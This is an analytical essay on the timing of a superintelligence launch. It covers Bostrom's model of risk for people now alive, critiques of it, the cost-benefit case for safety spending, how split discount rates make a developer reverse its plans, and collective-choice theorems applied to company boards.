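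Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire in practice. A pause that comes too early may make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. Work may move to secret programmes or less careful countries, and a temporary ban may become permanent. He thinks a pause is least likely to cause such problems if the leading developer is the one that pauses, using up its lead over its rivals. But he puts current leads at a few months, so a developer acting alone could not pause for the 1.3 years his model often recommends.

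### Old and young, rich and poor

The best launch date for the average person is too late for some people and too early for others. The next table applies Bostrom's formulas to people with different amounts of life left, again with ρ = 3%, a doubling of quality, and an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Expected years left | Acceptable risk, launch now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
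| 10 | 88% | 3 months |
| 40 | 72% | 6.7 years |
| 60 | 67% | 8.4 years |

Older people lose less if the launch goes wrong and are less likely to survive a delay. People with a poor quality of life also have less to lose. If a launch would give everyone the same standard of living, someone whose life would become four times as good should accept a risk of up to 86%, compared with 58% for someone whose life would become a third better.

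These figures assume that everyone gets the treatments. Someone with only a 10% chance of getting them would still face the full risk of extinction. At ρ = 3% and with no change in quality of life, that person should accept a risk of at most 7%, compared with 44% for someone who is certain to get them. Poor people have the most to gain from a successful launch that benefits everyone, but they could also be the most likely to miss out. Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would share in the gains.

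Bostrom considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Old, ill and poor people tend to be worse off and to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier. He reports that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

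Someone could reply that people who reach seventy have already had a full life, so we should give priority to the young. This would favour a much later launch. Bostrom answers that extra years in old age now seem less valuable mainly because they often bring illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not settle whether a seventy-year-old's chance of another thousand years should count for as much as a child's chance of reaching seventy.

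### What existing people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to Bostrom's decision to study this perspective first and leave future generations for later work, which may come too late to matter. In a note that opens the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he may never write that later work and that anyone choosing a date all things considered would need it. He also says that his models do not support any particular policy. Häggström thinks these caveats allow Bostrom to argue for haste and then deny having recommended it.

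Bostrom has replied to similar criticism that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He also points out that his earlier papers mostly counted everyone who might ever live. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but the launch dates are of little use to anyone who gives future generations even modest weight.

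Another reader proposed testing this by supposing that living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With no discounting and an initial risk of 50% that shrinks by 10% a year, this sacrifice would delay the launch from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

Concern for the future is also a problem within the person-affecting view, because living people care about the future. They want their children to do well, and many want humanity to continue. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. In the paper, Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since some people would delay AI development for their grandchildren's sake and others would speed it up for their parents' sake. But this argument covers only relatives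 who are already alive.

Bostrom has also argued that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on problems such as climate change and nuclear waste. That suggests people care less about later generations, but not that they are indifferent to whether those generations exist. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

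The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to accept the risk of an operation, but a developer would be deciding for everyone. Häggström argues that a launch should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Ord, discussing possible forms of a moratorium, thinks it would be very hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity wanted it. Bostrom expects the outcome to depend on processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and is more interested in how people can improve it at the margin. He may be right about how the decision will be made, but that does not give a company permission to make it.

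A further objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. Suppose a developer could give 3% of people a life expectancy of 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, exactly as it would with a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find this monstrous. Yet the gamble with extinction seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because in the first case the surviving 3% could rebuild.

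Bostrom first replies that the launch-or-never model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing technology to develop, and that the offer leaves some people with vastly longer lives than others, which is unfair even if everyone had the same chance. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the distinction between killing and allowing is less help to a developer, because the developer would be launching the dangerous system itself.

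Several critics also think Bostrom gives too little attention to other ways of extending life. He considers a large fall in mortality before the launch, in which case the best pause is about 15 years if the system is already available, the initial risk is 50% and the discount rate is 1.5%. But he does not estimate how likely such a fall is. If living people had a 20% chance of reaching the same 1,400 years through ordinary medical progress, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 312 years, and the acceptable risk in the undiscounted launch-or-never model would drop from 97% to 78%.

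### Paying for safety

Shulman and Thornley appeal to the interests of existing people to argue for more government spending. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% risk, over the next century, of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. By that estimate, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

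They propose a set of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including AI safety research, better detection of new diseases and steps to prevent nuclear war. Suppose the measures lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
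- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces its present value to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans who are already alive, so their share is $517 billion.

The measures therefore pass a cost-benefit test even at a high discount rate and with no weight on foreigners or future generations. If they cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the discount rate is 3% and each life is valued at $11.8 million, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The cut in risk is the least certain input. Shulman and Thornley defend it as modest, since the measures need to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every 1,000 ways the decade might go. At their cautious values, and counting only Americans alive today, the measures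 break even with a cut of about 0.08 percentage points.

Bostrom's conclusion is compatible with this one because spending money on safety need not delay the launch. In his undiscounted model with an initial risk of 50%, if extra funding raises safety progress from 10% to 50% a year, the best wait falls from 9.4 to 3.9 years, the risk at launch falls from 19% to 3%, and life expectancy rises from about 910 to 1,230 years. People who hope to benefit from an early launch therefore have a strong interest in paying for safety research.

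The two arguments recommend different choices only when more safety requires more time. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive living people of cures, but they do not assume that AI will extend lives by centuries. The choice depends heavily on how likely that is. Suppose the launch risk is about 1%, a year's delay would halve it, and we use the actual number of deaths each year with no discounting. A developer that counts only living people should then wait unless it thinks a safe launch has more than about a 7% chance of curing ageing.

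## Using different discount rates for benefits and for risks

The models so far apply the same discount rate to every possible outcome of a launch. A developer might object that hours saved at work and the deaths of billions of people are too different to share a rate. It could instead use split discount rates, with one rate for outcomes such as user benefits and another for outcomes such as catastrophic losses.

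### Where to draw the line

The most direct approach is to set the rate by type of outcome. A developer might discount user benefits at 5% a year and catastrophic losses at 1%, on the reasoning that a convenience matters less to people who already have many, while a death in 2080 is as great a loss as a death now.

A split by horizon uses a high rate for the near term and a low one after it, for benefits and risks alike. Jamison and Jamison (2010) explain that this is attractive because a constant rate can give the far future noticeable weight only if it hardly discounts the next few decades. At a rate of 5% for thirty years and 1% after that, an outcome a century away keeps 11% of its weight. A constant rate would have to be 2.2% to do the same, and would leave an outcome thirty years away with 52% of its weight instead of 22%.

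Discount rates can be split by person, with one rate for a person's own later life and another for other people's lives. Someone who neglects their own old age bears the harm themselves, but that doesn't entitle them to neglect the old age of others.

### A developer that changes its mind

Take a hypothetical developer that discounts benefits at 5% and catastrophic losses at 1%. Whenever it releases its system, the release brings a benefit of 1 and an expected loss of 0.5 in the same year. (The expected loss already allows for how unlikely the catastrophe is.) Judged t years in advance, the release is worth:

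e^(−0.05t) − 0.5e^(−0.01t)

| Years until release | Weighted benefit | Weighted loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Release |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.45 | Release |
| 17 | 0.43 | 0.42 | Release |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.41 | Refuse |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.30 | Refuse |

The decision changes when e^(−0.04t) equals 0.5, at about 17.3 years. The developer therefore favours releasing a system today but plans to refuse any release more than about 17.3 years away.

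Suppose the system will be ready in 20 years. The developer can sincerely promise today not to release it. Less than three years later, when the launch is 17.3 years away, the developer starts to favour releasing it, although it has learned nothing new. By launch day it thinks the benefit is twice the loss. With a single rate, the ratio of benefit to loss would stay the same as the launch approached, so the decision would never change.

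The reversal happens sooner when the benefit and the expected loss are closer in size. If the benefit were only 10% larger than the expected loss, the developer would plan to refuse any release more than 2.4 years away. A developer that instead discounts losses at 5% and benefits at 1%, and faces a loss twice as large as the benefit, would refuse to release today but plan to release in 20 years, then change its mind as the date approached.

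The rate on benefits hardly matters for a decision today about a one-year delay, because users lose the benefit almost at once. In the report's opening example, with a catastrophe fifty years away, the split gives the same threshold as a single rate of 1%, a cut in risk of 0.03 percentage points. Both rates matter if the delay deprives users of some benefit every year forever. For a catastrophe that starts at once, a single rate then cancels out, leaving a threshold of 2 percentage points. With split rates, the endless loss of benefit is worth 20 years of b and the catastrophe is worth 100 years of v, so the threshold falls to 0.4 points.

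### Measuring delay from the moment of choice

The reversal happens because the developer measures every delay from the moment when it chooses. While the launch is 20 years away, each unit of loss counts 2.2 times as much as a unit of benefit. When the launch arrives, both are immediate and count equally.

Pakhnin's *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2021) works through the same algebra for a planner that discounts two people's wellbeing at different rates. The planner abandons its earlier plans if it starts afresh with the same weights at each date, but sticks to those plans if it carries the weights over from the first date.

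A developer can keep the same discount weights for later decisions by tying them to calendar dates. Suppose it sets them in 2026. A benefit in 2046 then has a weight of 0.37 and a loss in 2046 has a weight of 0.82, whether the developer is choosing in 2026 or in 2046. On launch day in 2046, it still counts a unit of loss 2.2 times as heavily as a unit of benefit, so it still refuses to launch. The ratio rises to 7.4 by 2076.

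This makes the plan time-consistent, but it also makes the decision depend on when the developer adopted its policy. A company that adopted the same rates in 2046 would release an identical system. To justify the difference, the older company would need to show that losses matter more, relative to benefits, in 2046 than in 2026. Pakhnin shows more generally that a chooser can apply the same preferences at every date and also keep to its earlier plans only if it uses a single constant rate.

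Someone who foresees the reversal can also pick the best plan among those they will actually follow. If the developer knows that it will release the system in 20 years regardless of what it intends now, it might decide not to build the system.

### The beta-delta model

Present bias is a split by horizon in which the high rate covers only the first period. Collins, in *Present bias*, sets out the standard model, which has two discount factors. The long-term factor, δ, applies once for every period of delay. The short-term factor, β, applies once to everything that is not immediate. If u₀ is wellbeing now and u₁, u₂ and so on are wellbeing in later periods, the total is:

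u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

With β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, an outcome one period away keeps 67.5% of its weight, and one eight periods away keeps 32%. Without present bias, the figures would be 90% and 43%. The first period of delay reduces the weight by 32.5%, and each later period reduces the remaining weight by 10%.

Suppose a developer has β = 0.75 and δ = 0.99, with periods of a year. Releasing its current system now is worth 1, and releasing a safer version next year is worth 1.2. The later release has a weighted value of 1.2 × 0.75 × 0.99, or 0.89, so the developer releases now. For the system it will finish next year, releasing at once has a weighted value of 0.74 and holding it for a further year has a weighted value of 0.88, so the developer plans to hold it. When next year comes, the developer faces the same choice as before and releases that system at once, and each year it again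 plans to hold the next one.

Present bias, like using different discount rates for benefits and risks, causes a developer to reverse its plans only if the extra weight shifts to each new year as that year becomes the present. If an epidemic made AI diagnosis unusually valuable in 2026, a developer could give that year's benefits extra weight without later reversing its plans, because it would not transfer the extra weight to 2027. The lower discount rates that governments use for more distant years need not cause reversals either when they come from uncertainty about the right rate, as in Weitzman's argument.

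*Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) found that much of people's steep early discounting comes from difficulty with the arithmetic. This weakens the defence that steep early discounting is justified because people choose that way. The study asked people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments that shrink by a fixed percentage, such as $50 reduced by 4% twelve times. The shrinking payment is worth about $31, and impatience cannot affect that value because nobody waits. People still behaved as if they were very impatient over the first few steps and much less so over later ones. Fitting the beta-delta model to these answers gave a β of 0.85, which would normally count as strong evidence of present bias.

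Enke and colleagues attribute about 85% of the fall in impatience over longer delays to errors of this kind. But another test showed present bias. People became more patient when the experimenters delayed both the earlier and the later payment by the same amount, and this effect was unrelated to mistakes. A developer that based its discount rates on people's choices would therefore copy both their arithmetic errors and a preference that leads people to abandon their plans.

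### One's own future and other people's

Splitting the discount rate by person separates two questions that a single rate combines. *Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs* uses the example of safer nuclear waste disposal, which lowers the risk of death for several generations. The first question is how someone born in a later generation should value a lower risk of dying at 40. The answer depends on how people trade off different parts of their own lives, so the paper discounts the benefit back to that person's birth. The second question is how much one generation's benefits should count today compared with another's.

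Suppose people discount their own futures at 3% a year, and a developer gives every generation equal weight. Someone born in 2066 turns 30 in 2096. Discounted back to their birth, their wellbeing in that year has a weight of 41%. At a single rate of 3% starting in 2026, it would have a weight of 12%.

The method gives older people's wellbeing less weight than younger people's in the same year, which seems unfair. Someone born in 2026 will be 70 in 2096, so their wellbeing that year has a weight of 12%, less than a third of the 30-year-old's. The developer could avoid this by discounting each living person's future from the present instead of from their birth. In 2066 it would then give both people's wellbeing in 2096 a weight of 41%. But in 2026 it would have given the older person's a weight of 12% and the younger person's 41%, so its plans could reverse again.

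A simpler rule would discount effects on people now alive at 3% and effects on everyone born later at 1%. Wellbeing fifty years from now would then have a weight of 22% for a child born just before the decision and 61% for a child born just after it. Viscusi, in *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, argues that preferential rates for later generations produce inconsistencies and anomalies, and criticises American guidelines for allowing them without limit. The example of the two children illustrates this problem and gives a reason to avoid weights that jump at an arbitrary date, but it does not show that everyone should discount other people's lives as steeply as their own.

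### The postponement argument

Health economists have argued about separate rates for decades, because medical programmes cost money and produce years of life. *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects* (Keeler and Cretin, 1983) makes the best-known objection. If analysts discount costs but not lives saved, delaying a programme improves its cost-effectiveness unless its ability to save lives falls too quickly.

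Suppose a programme costs £1 million and saves 100 lives, whenever it runs, and analysts discount money at 5% and lives at 1%. If the programme starts now, it costs £10,000 per life saved. If it starts in ten years, its discounted cost is £607,000 and it saves the equivalent of 90 lives, or about £6,700 per life. If it starts in thirty years, it costs about £3,000 per life. Each further year of delay lowers the cost per life by about 4%, so by this measure it is always better to wait another year.

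The same reasoning would make a developer put off paying for safety research. The developer would choose a low rate for catastrophic losses to protect people, but applying that rate would repeatedly favor starting the protection later. In practice, much safety work fails the condition about effectiveness. For example, tests that could prevent a dangerous launch lose all their value at once when the launch happens.

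The argument also depends on ranking programmes by their cost per life saved. Suppose instead that a life is valued at £2 million. The lives the programme saves are then worth £199 million more than its cost if it starts now, and about £180 million more if it starts in ten years, so it should start now. Each year's delay saves 5% of the cost but loses 1% of the value of the lives, so delay helps only if the lives are worth less than five times the programme's cost. This may be why, as *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* reports, some economists think the paradox has limited practical significance.

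An older argument for equal rates assumes that the money value of a life is constant. If a life is always worth £2 million, then at a 5% discount rate a life saved in ten years is worth £1.2 million now, or 61% of a life saved today. Lives therefore have to be discounted at 5% a year, just as money is. John, Koerber and Schad (2019) reply in *Differential discounting in the economic evaluation of healthcare programs* that this argument, and the other well-known consistency arguments, work only if the money value of health stays the same. If the value of a life rises by 4% a year, it will be almost £3 million in ten years. That is worth £1.8 million now, or 90% of a life saved today, which implies a discount rate of 1% for lives.

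### Health and environmental goods

Dutch rules for appraising medical treatments use this reasoning. Zorginstituut Nederland's *Guideline for economic evaluations in healthcare* (2024) discounts costs at 3% and health effects at 1.5%. The gap is its estimate of how fast the money value of health grows each year, based on studies that found between 0.6% and 2.9%. The lowest estimate would have given health a discount rate of 2.4%, and the highest 0.1%. Before the 2024 revision the rate for costs was 4%, according to ISPOR's *The New Dutch Guideline for Economic Evaluations in Healthcare*, and the rate for effects was already 1.5%. By the new guideline's formula, the old rates implied that the value of health grew by 2.5% a year.

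Freeman and Groom would end HM Treasury's separate 1.5% discount rate for health, but they would lower the rate from 3% to 1.5% for projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as preparations for a pandemic. These projects, which they call social insurance, pay off most when people have become poorer and an extra pound does more good.

If an AI disaster left survivors in poverty, their poverty could justify a lower discount rate for measures against it. This reasoning does not apply to extinction, because there would be no survivors. For irreversible outcomes such as extinction, Freeman and Groom recommend real options analysis, which counts the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

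Other health agencies have not settled on separate rates. International guidelines commonly recommend discounting both costs and health effects at 3%. WHO-CHOICE, the World Health Organization's programme for comparing health measures, publishes one set of results with both discounted at 3% and another with health effects undiscounted. *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting* explains that the programme does not want to take sides in a healthy scientific debate.

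Environmental economists, including Weikard and Zhu and Hoel and Sterner, have studied separate rates for nature. The motive is growing scarcity. If factories produce more each year while forests do not grow, people will have plenty of manufactured goods and will value an extra hectare of forest more highly. John and colleagues summarise Hoel and Sterner's formula for the gap between the two rates when the substitutability of the goods is constant:

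gap = (g − n)/σ

Here g is the growth rate of ordinary consumption, n is the growth rate of the natural good, and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. If consumption grows by 2% a year and forests do not grow, the gap is 2 percentage points at σ = 1 and 4 points at σ = 0.5. If the two are perfect substitutes, there is no gap.

John and colleagues apply the same formula to health in Germany. They expect consumption to grow by about 1.55% a year and health by 0.1%, a difference of 1.45 points. The formula multiplies this difference by 1/σ, which in this model equals the percentage by which willingness to pay for health rises when income rises by 1%. Most studies put 1/σ between 0.2 and 1, so the gap between the discount rates for consumption and health is between about 0.3 and 1.5 points. The health growth figure covers only longer lives. If quality of life is also improving, the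 gap should be smaller.

The Skoll Centre's *Re-evaluating Investment Risk & Return* proposes separate discount rates for many forms of capital, on the grounds that they grow and regenerate at different speeds. This is a good reason to expect their relative values to change, but using separate rates is not the only way to account for that change.

### One rate with changing values

Freeman and Groom's method for health is to raise its future money value and discount everything at one rate. The same method works for other goods. They want the discount rate to cover only timing and risk, and the estimates of costs and benefits to cover everything else. John and colleagues warn that using separate rates may lead people to confuse how much health is worth with how much later outcomes count.

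The developer in the example could follow this advice by discounting everything at 5% and assuming that the harm from a given catastrophe grows by 4% a year relative to the benefit. The expected loss from a release in year t is then 0.5e^(0.04t), and discounting it at 5% gives 0.5e^(−0.01t), as before. The developer still plans to refuse a release in 20 years, but this time it keeps to that plan when the date arrives, because the expected loss has actually risen to 1.11 and the benefit is 1.

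This gives the same decisions as weights tied to calendar dates, but with the justification those weights lacked. It also makes the assumption easier to check. For example, discounting benefits at 5% and risks at 1% implies that the same catastrophe will be 7.4 times as bad in fifty years, relative to the same user benefit, which few people who chose those rates would have forecast explicitly.

### Which reasons for a split survive

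The growing value of life is still a reason to change the estimates, but it supports a much smaller gap than 4 points. The German study implies a gap of at most 1.5 points, and the Treasury's older figures imply 2. With a gap of 1.5 points, the developer in the example would refuse only releases more than 46 years away. With a gap of 0.3 points, that threshold would rise to 231 years.

This reason also supports different rates for money and lives, not for benefits and risks. An AI system that diagnoses illness saves lives, and a catastrophe destroys wealth as well as people. A developer that discounted deaths in a catastrophe at a low rate and deaths from untreated illness at a high one would be treating the same loss in two ways. Measuring both benefits and risks in wellbeing, as in the earlier examples, avoids this problem.

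A release may benefit some people and endanger others, and this can matter if special relationships justify giving some people more weight. But the weight given to a person should apply to both the benefits and the harms that person receives. If a developer gives someone born in 2066 half the weight of a present user, it should halve both the good and the harm its system would do that person. Users' impatience about their own lives cannot justify a high discount rate for benefits alone either, because they would discount their own later losses just as much.

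Uncertainty can justify different discount rates when it affects only the benefits or only the risks. The Treasury's older rate of 3.5% includes 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk. If a developer's forecast of losses already allows for the chance that some other disaster comes first, applying the full rate counts that chance twice, so the developer should subtract the percentage point from the rate for losses. If its forecast of benefits also allows for other disasters, it should subtract the same amount from the rate for benefits, which makes the two rates equal again.

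A risk that affects only the benefits belongs in the forecast of benefits. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that a rival product will make the developer's system redundant, without making its release any less dangerous. The expected benefit of a release in 20 years is then about 0.45, less than the expected loss of 0.5, so a firm commitment to release is a mistake. A plan to release only if no rival has appeared can still be right, because the benefit in that case is 1. If the developer refuses the firm commitment today but releases the system in 20 years after finding that it is still needed, it is acting on new information that its plan could have allowed for from the start, not reversing its preferences.

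## Why a group does not discount like one person

So far the developer has decided as one person would. In practice, several people usually decide together, and they may disagree about how much weight to give later outcomes. Such a group can reverse its own plans even if no member deciding alone ever would.

### Two directors with equal say

Suppose two directors run a developer, and the company chooses the option with the higher average value between them. One director discounts outcomes by 1% for each year of delay (a yearly discount factor of 0.99), and the other by 20% (a factor of 0.80). Releasing a system yields an immediate benefit of 10, while holding it for five years yields 15.

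Holding is worth 15 × 0.99⁵, or 14.3, to the patient director, who therefore wants to hold. It is worth 15 × 0.80⁵, or 4.9, to the impatient director, who wants to release. The average is 9.6, less than 10, so the company releases.

Now suppose the directors are planning for another system, which will be ready in ten years and offers the same two options. Seen from today, releasing it on completion has an average value of 5.1 and holding it for five more years has an average value of 6.7, so the company plans to hold. When the ten years have passed, the directors face the original choice again, and they release. The company's preference switches about ten months before the system is ready, even though neither director changes their mind. The patient director always wanted to hold, and the impatient director always wanted to release.

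| Years ahead | Patient director's weight | Impatient director's weight | Average weight | Fall in the average over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 64% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 51% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 82% | 1% | 41% | 1.3% |

Both directors care fully about the present, so their views count equally in choices about it. The impatient director cares so little about year 20 that the patient director's view almost settles any choice about that year. The company's discount rate therefore starts midway between the two directors' rates and falls towards the lower one.

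This is a form of present bias. If a quarter of a group cared only about the present and the rest shared one constant discount rate, the group's weights would exactly match those of the beta-delta model with β = 0.75.

### The theorem

The economists Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that the trouble does not come from taking averages. They consider a group whose members all live with the same stream of outcomes. Each member discounts at a constant rate, and at least two of the rates differ. The group ranks possible streams by giving each one a value, and we might want its ranking to meet three conditions:

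- **Unanimity.** If every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- **No dictator.** The group's ranking is not simply the ranking of one member.
- **Time consistency.** The group ranks two streams the same way if it postpones both and puts the same outcome in front of each. Its ranking also ignores any dates on which the two streams are identical.

If the values change smoothly with the outcomes, any group ranking that respects unanimity and follows more than one member must be inconsistent.

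"Dictator" has an unusually weak meaning here. Pakhnin points out that a group would count as a dictatorship if it always followed whichever member had the median discount rate, even though a change in membership could change who that member is.

The proof starts from Koopmans's work on ranking endless futures, which implies that a time-consistent group must discount at one constant rate. If that rate is lower than every member's, the group will sometimes postpone a benefit that all of them would rather have sooner, and if it is higher than every member's, the group will sometimes take a benefit early when all of them would rather wait. Either case violates unanimity.

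A compromise between the members' rates is a harder case. Suppose the two directors settle on 8.6% a year, which gives an outcome five years away a weight of 64%, the average of their two weights. Someone then proposes a change that adds 4 units of benefit now, removes 13 in five years and adds 10 in ten years.

- The impatient director values the change at 4 − 4.26 + 1.07, or +0.81.
- The patient director values it at 4 − 12.36 + 9.04, or +0.68.
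- At the compromise rate it is worth 4 − 8.31 + 4.09, or −0.22.

The company would reject a change that both directors want. The change brings an early gain, then a loss, then a late gain. The impatient director wants it for the early gain and gives little weight to what follows, while the patient director wants it for the late gain. The company rejects it because the compromise rate gives the loss more weight, relative to the gains on either side, than the average of the two directors' weights does. Jackson and Yariv show how to build such a change for any rate that lies between the members' rates and matches none of them. To avoid rejecting changes that every member wants, the group must therefore use one member's rate, and a similar construction shows that it must also share that member's view of how good each outcome is.

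The theorem applies only when outcomes fall on at least three dates. When each option has one outcome on one date, as in the opening example, a compromise rate works. At 8.6% the directors would always release, whether the system was ready today or in ten years, and would never overrule a preference they both held. But a real release brings benefits over many years and perhaps a catastrophe later, so the theorem applies to it.

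The theorem also does not establish how much harm a compromise rate does. In the example, the directors give up a change worth 0.7 or 0.8 to each of them, which may be a small loss in exchange for plans they can rely on.

### Voting in circles

The directors could try to avoid this by voting. Suppose a third director joins who discounts at 8.6% a year, and the three vote on whether to make no change (plan A), the change above (plan B), or a variant of it (plan C). The table shows what each plan is worth to each director.

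| Plan | Now | In 5 years | In 10 years | Patient director | Middle director | Impatient director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +4 | −13 | +10 | +0.68 | −0.22 | +0.81 |
| C | +5 | −13 | +8 | −0.13 | −0.04 | +1.60 |

B beats A with the votes of the patient and impatient directors. C beats B with the votes of the middle and impatient directors. A beats C with the votes of the patient and middle directors, so the board's choices are intransitive. If the board votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so a chair who sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

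Jackson and Yariv give an example with the same structure and prove that majority voting always allows such cycles when a group has at least three members and no majority shares a discount rate. The journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), extends the result to every non-dictatorial voting method.

The patient and impatient directors can together outvote the middle one, because a plan with outcomes on several dates can be better for both of them than the plan the middle director prefers. The median voter gets their way in many simple elections because the options lie along a single line, such as a tax rate from low to high.

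### Experiments with planners and groups

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) report an experiment in which subjects chose on behalf of other people. Three quarters of these "social planners" showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

The experiment had 60 subjects, at the University of California, Los Angeles, so the consistent 2% was one person. Each subject made 38 choices for groups of three. Nobody in a group had to wait. The experimenters created discount factors by paying members different amounts for tokens of different colours, each colour standing for a date. A member with a factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a token from the first date, 0.9 cents for one from the second and 0.81 cents for one from the third.

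In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same amount whatever the planner chose. One choice was between 105 tokens at the first date and 160 at the second, and the other was between 105 at the second date and 160 at the third.

| Choice | Member with factor 0.2 | Member with factor 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 at the first date | 105 | 105 | 210 |
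| 160 at the second date | 32 | 144 | 176 |
| 105 at the second date | 21 | 95 | 116 |
| 160 at the third date | 6 | 130 | 136 |

A planner who wants the largest total takes the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later ones in the second. More than a third of the subjects did this. About a third of all subjects acted throughout as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

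The experimenters set the discount factors, so the subjects' own impatience cannot explain the result. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that the experiment did not test time consistency, because no planner made a plan, waited, and then had a chance to abandon it. The experiment showed only that subjects chose differently when both options were postponed. The objection is right, but a planner who applied the same approach again at the later date would abandon the plan.

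*Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon, 2013) reports an experiment in which 60 subjects in Rennes attended three sessions. They chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, with delays of four weeks. They chose both alone and in groups of five, which decided by majority vote after members told each other how they meant to vote. Individuals were impatient and often inconsistent, while groups were patient and highly consistent. According to Pakhnin, 81% of group decisions were patient, compared with 42% of individual decisions.

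These groups do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that members' discount rates are fixed. Talking may have led members to agree, which would leave no differing rates to average. That is encouraging for a board, but agreeing to wait four weeks for money is easier than agreeing on how much people born in 2080 should count.

### Why trade does not solve the problem

If members can divide what they have, they can benefit from their different discount rates. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study groups that share resources efficiently, so that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Impatient members take more at first and patient members take more later. The group's discount rate is an average of the members' rates, giving more weight to members who better tolerate swings in their consumption. It usually falls over time, towards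 the rate of the most patient member.

Suppose the two directors have equal claims on a fixed yearly income, and the curvature of utility (γ) is 1 for both. If they can contract to trade income between years, the impatient director takes 95% of the income in the first year, 70% in year 10 and 22% in year 20. Both prefer this to splitting the income equally every year. Once they have signed the contract, they no longer have to agree on a common discount rate.

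The directors cannot make this kind of deal over a catastrophe. If a system causes human extinction, it comes on the same date for both of them, and the patient one cannot trade for a later date for themselves alone. Most of the people at risk are also outside the company and have no part in its bargains.

The directors can still trade money for votes. If they hold the system that will be ready in ten years instead of releasing it, the patient director gains 3.9 in today's value and the impatient one loses only 0.5. Both gain if the patient director pays the other an amount between these for a binding promise to hold. For a system that is ready today, the gain is 4.3 and the loss is 5.1, so no payment would satisfy both. It is therefore easier to buy an impatient colleague's agreement to a delay well before the system is ready.

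Even when members have private shares, a planner who keeps revising the division can be inconsistent. Pakhnin reports a theorem by the economist Stéphane Zuber that a planner who keeps the weight on each member's wellbeing the same at every date is consistent only if all members discount at the same constant rate.

### Weights that start from a fixed date

Millner and Heal argue that a group can be both consistent and non-dictatorial, because the theorem contains a hidden assumption. They separate three properties:

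- **Time consistency** has its ordinary meaning, that the group keeps to its plan.
- **Stationarity** means that, at any one moment, postponing two options equally does not change how the group ranks them.
- **Time invariance** means that the group judges the future in the same way whatever the calendar date.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group whose choices reflect the preferences of several members with different discount rates cannot be stationary, so it must give up either time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so in their model such a group must be time-inconsistent.

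To be consistent, the group must change how much say each member has over time. A member's say at a later date must be proportional to their original say multiplied by their discount factor for that date. In the example, the impatient director's say falls from 50% to 26% after five years and 11% after ten. With these shares, when the second system is ready, holding it is worth 13.3 to the company and releasing it is worth 10, so the company holds it as planned.

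Millner and Heal give an example in which this seems fair. The twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ada spends her half quickly and Bertha saves hers. Ten years later, a planner who ignored the past would see two sisters with unequal wealth and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think Ada has already had her share.

Ada loses her claim because she has already enjoyed the money, but if the company holds its system for ten years, the impatient director loses influence without having received anything for it.

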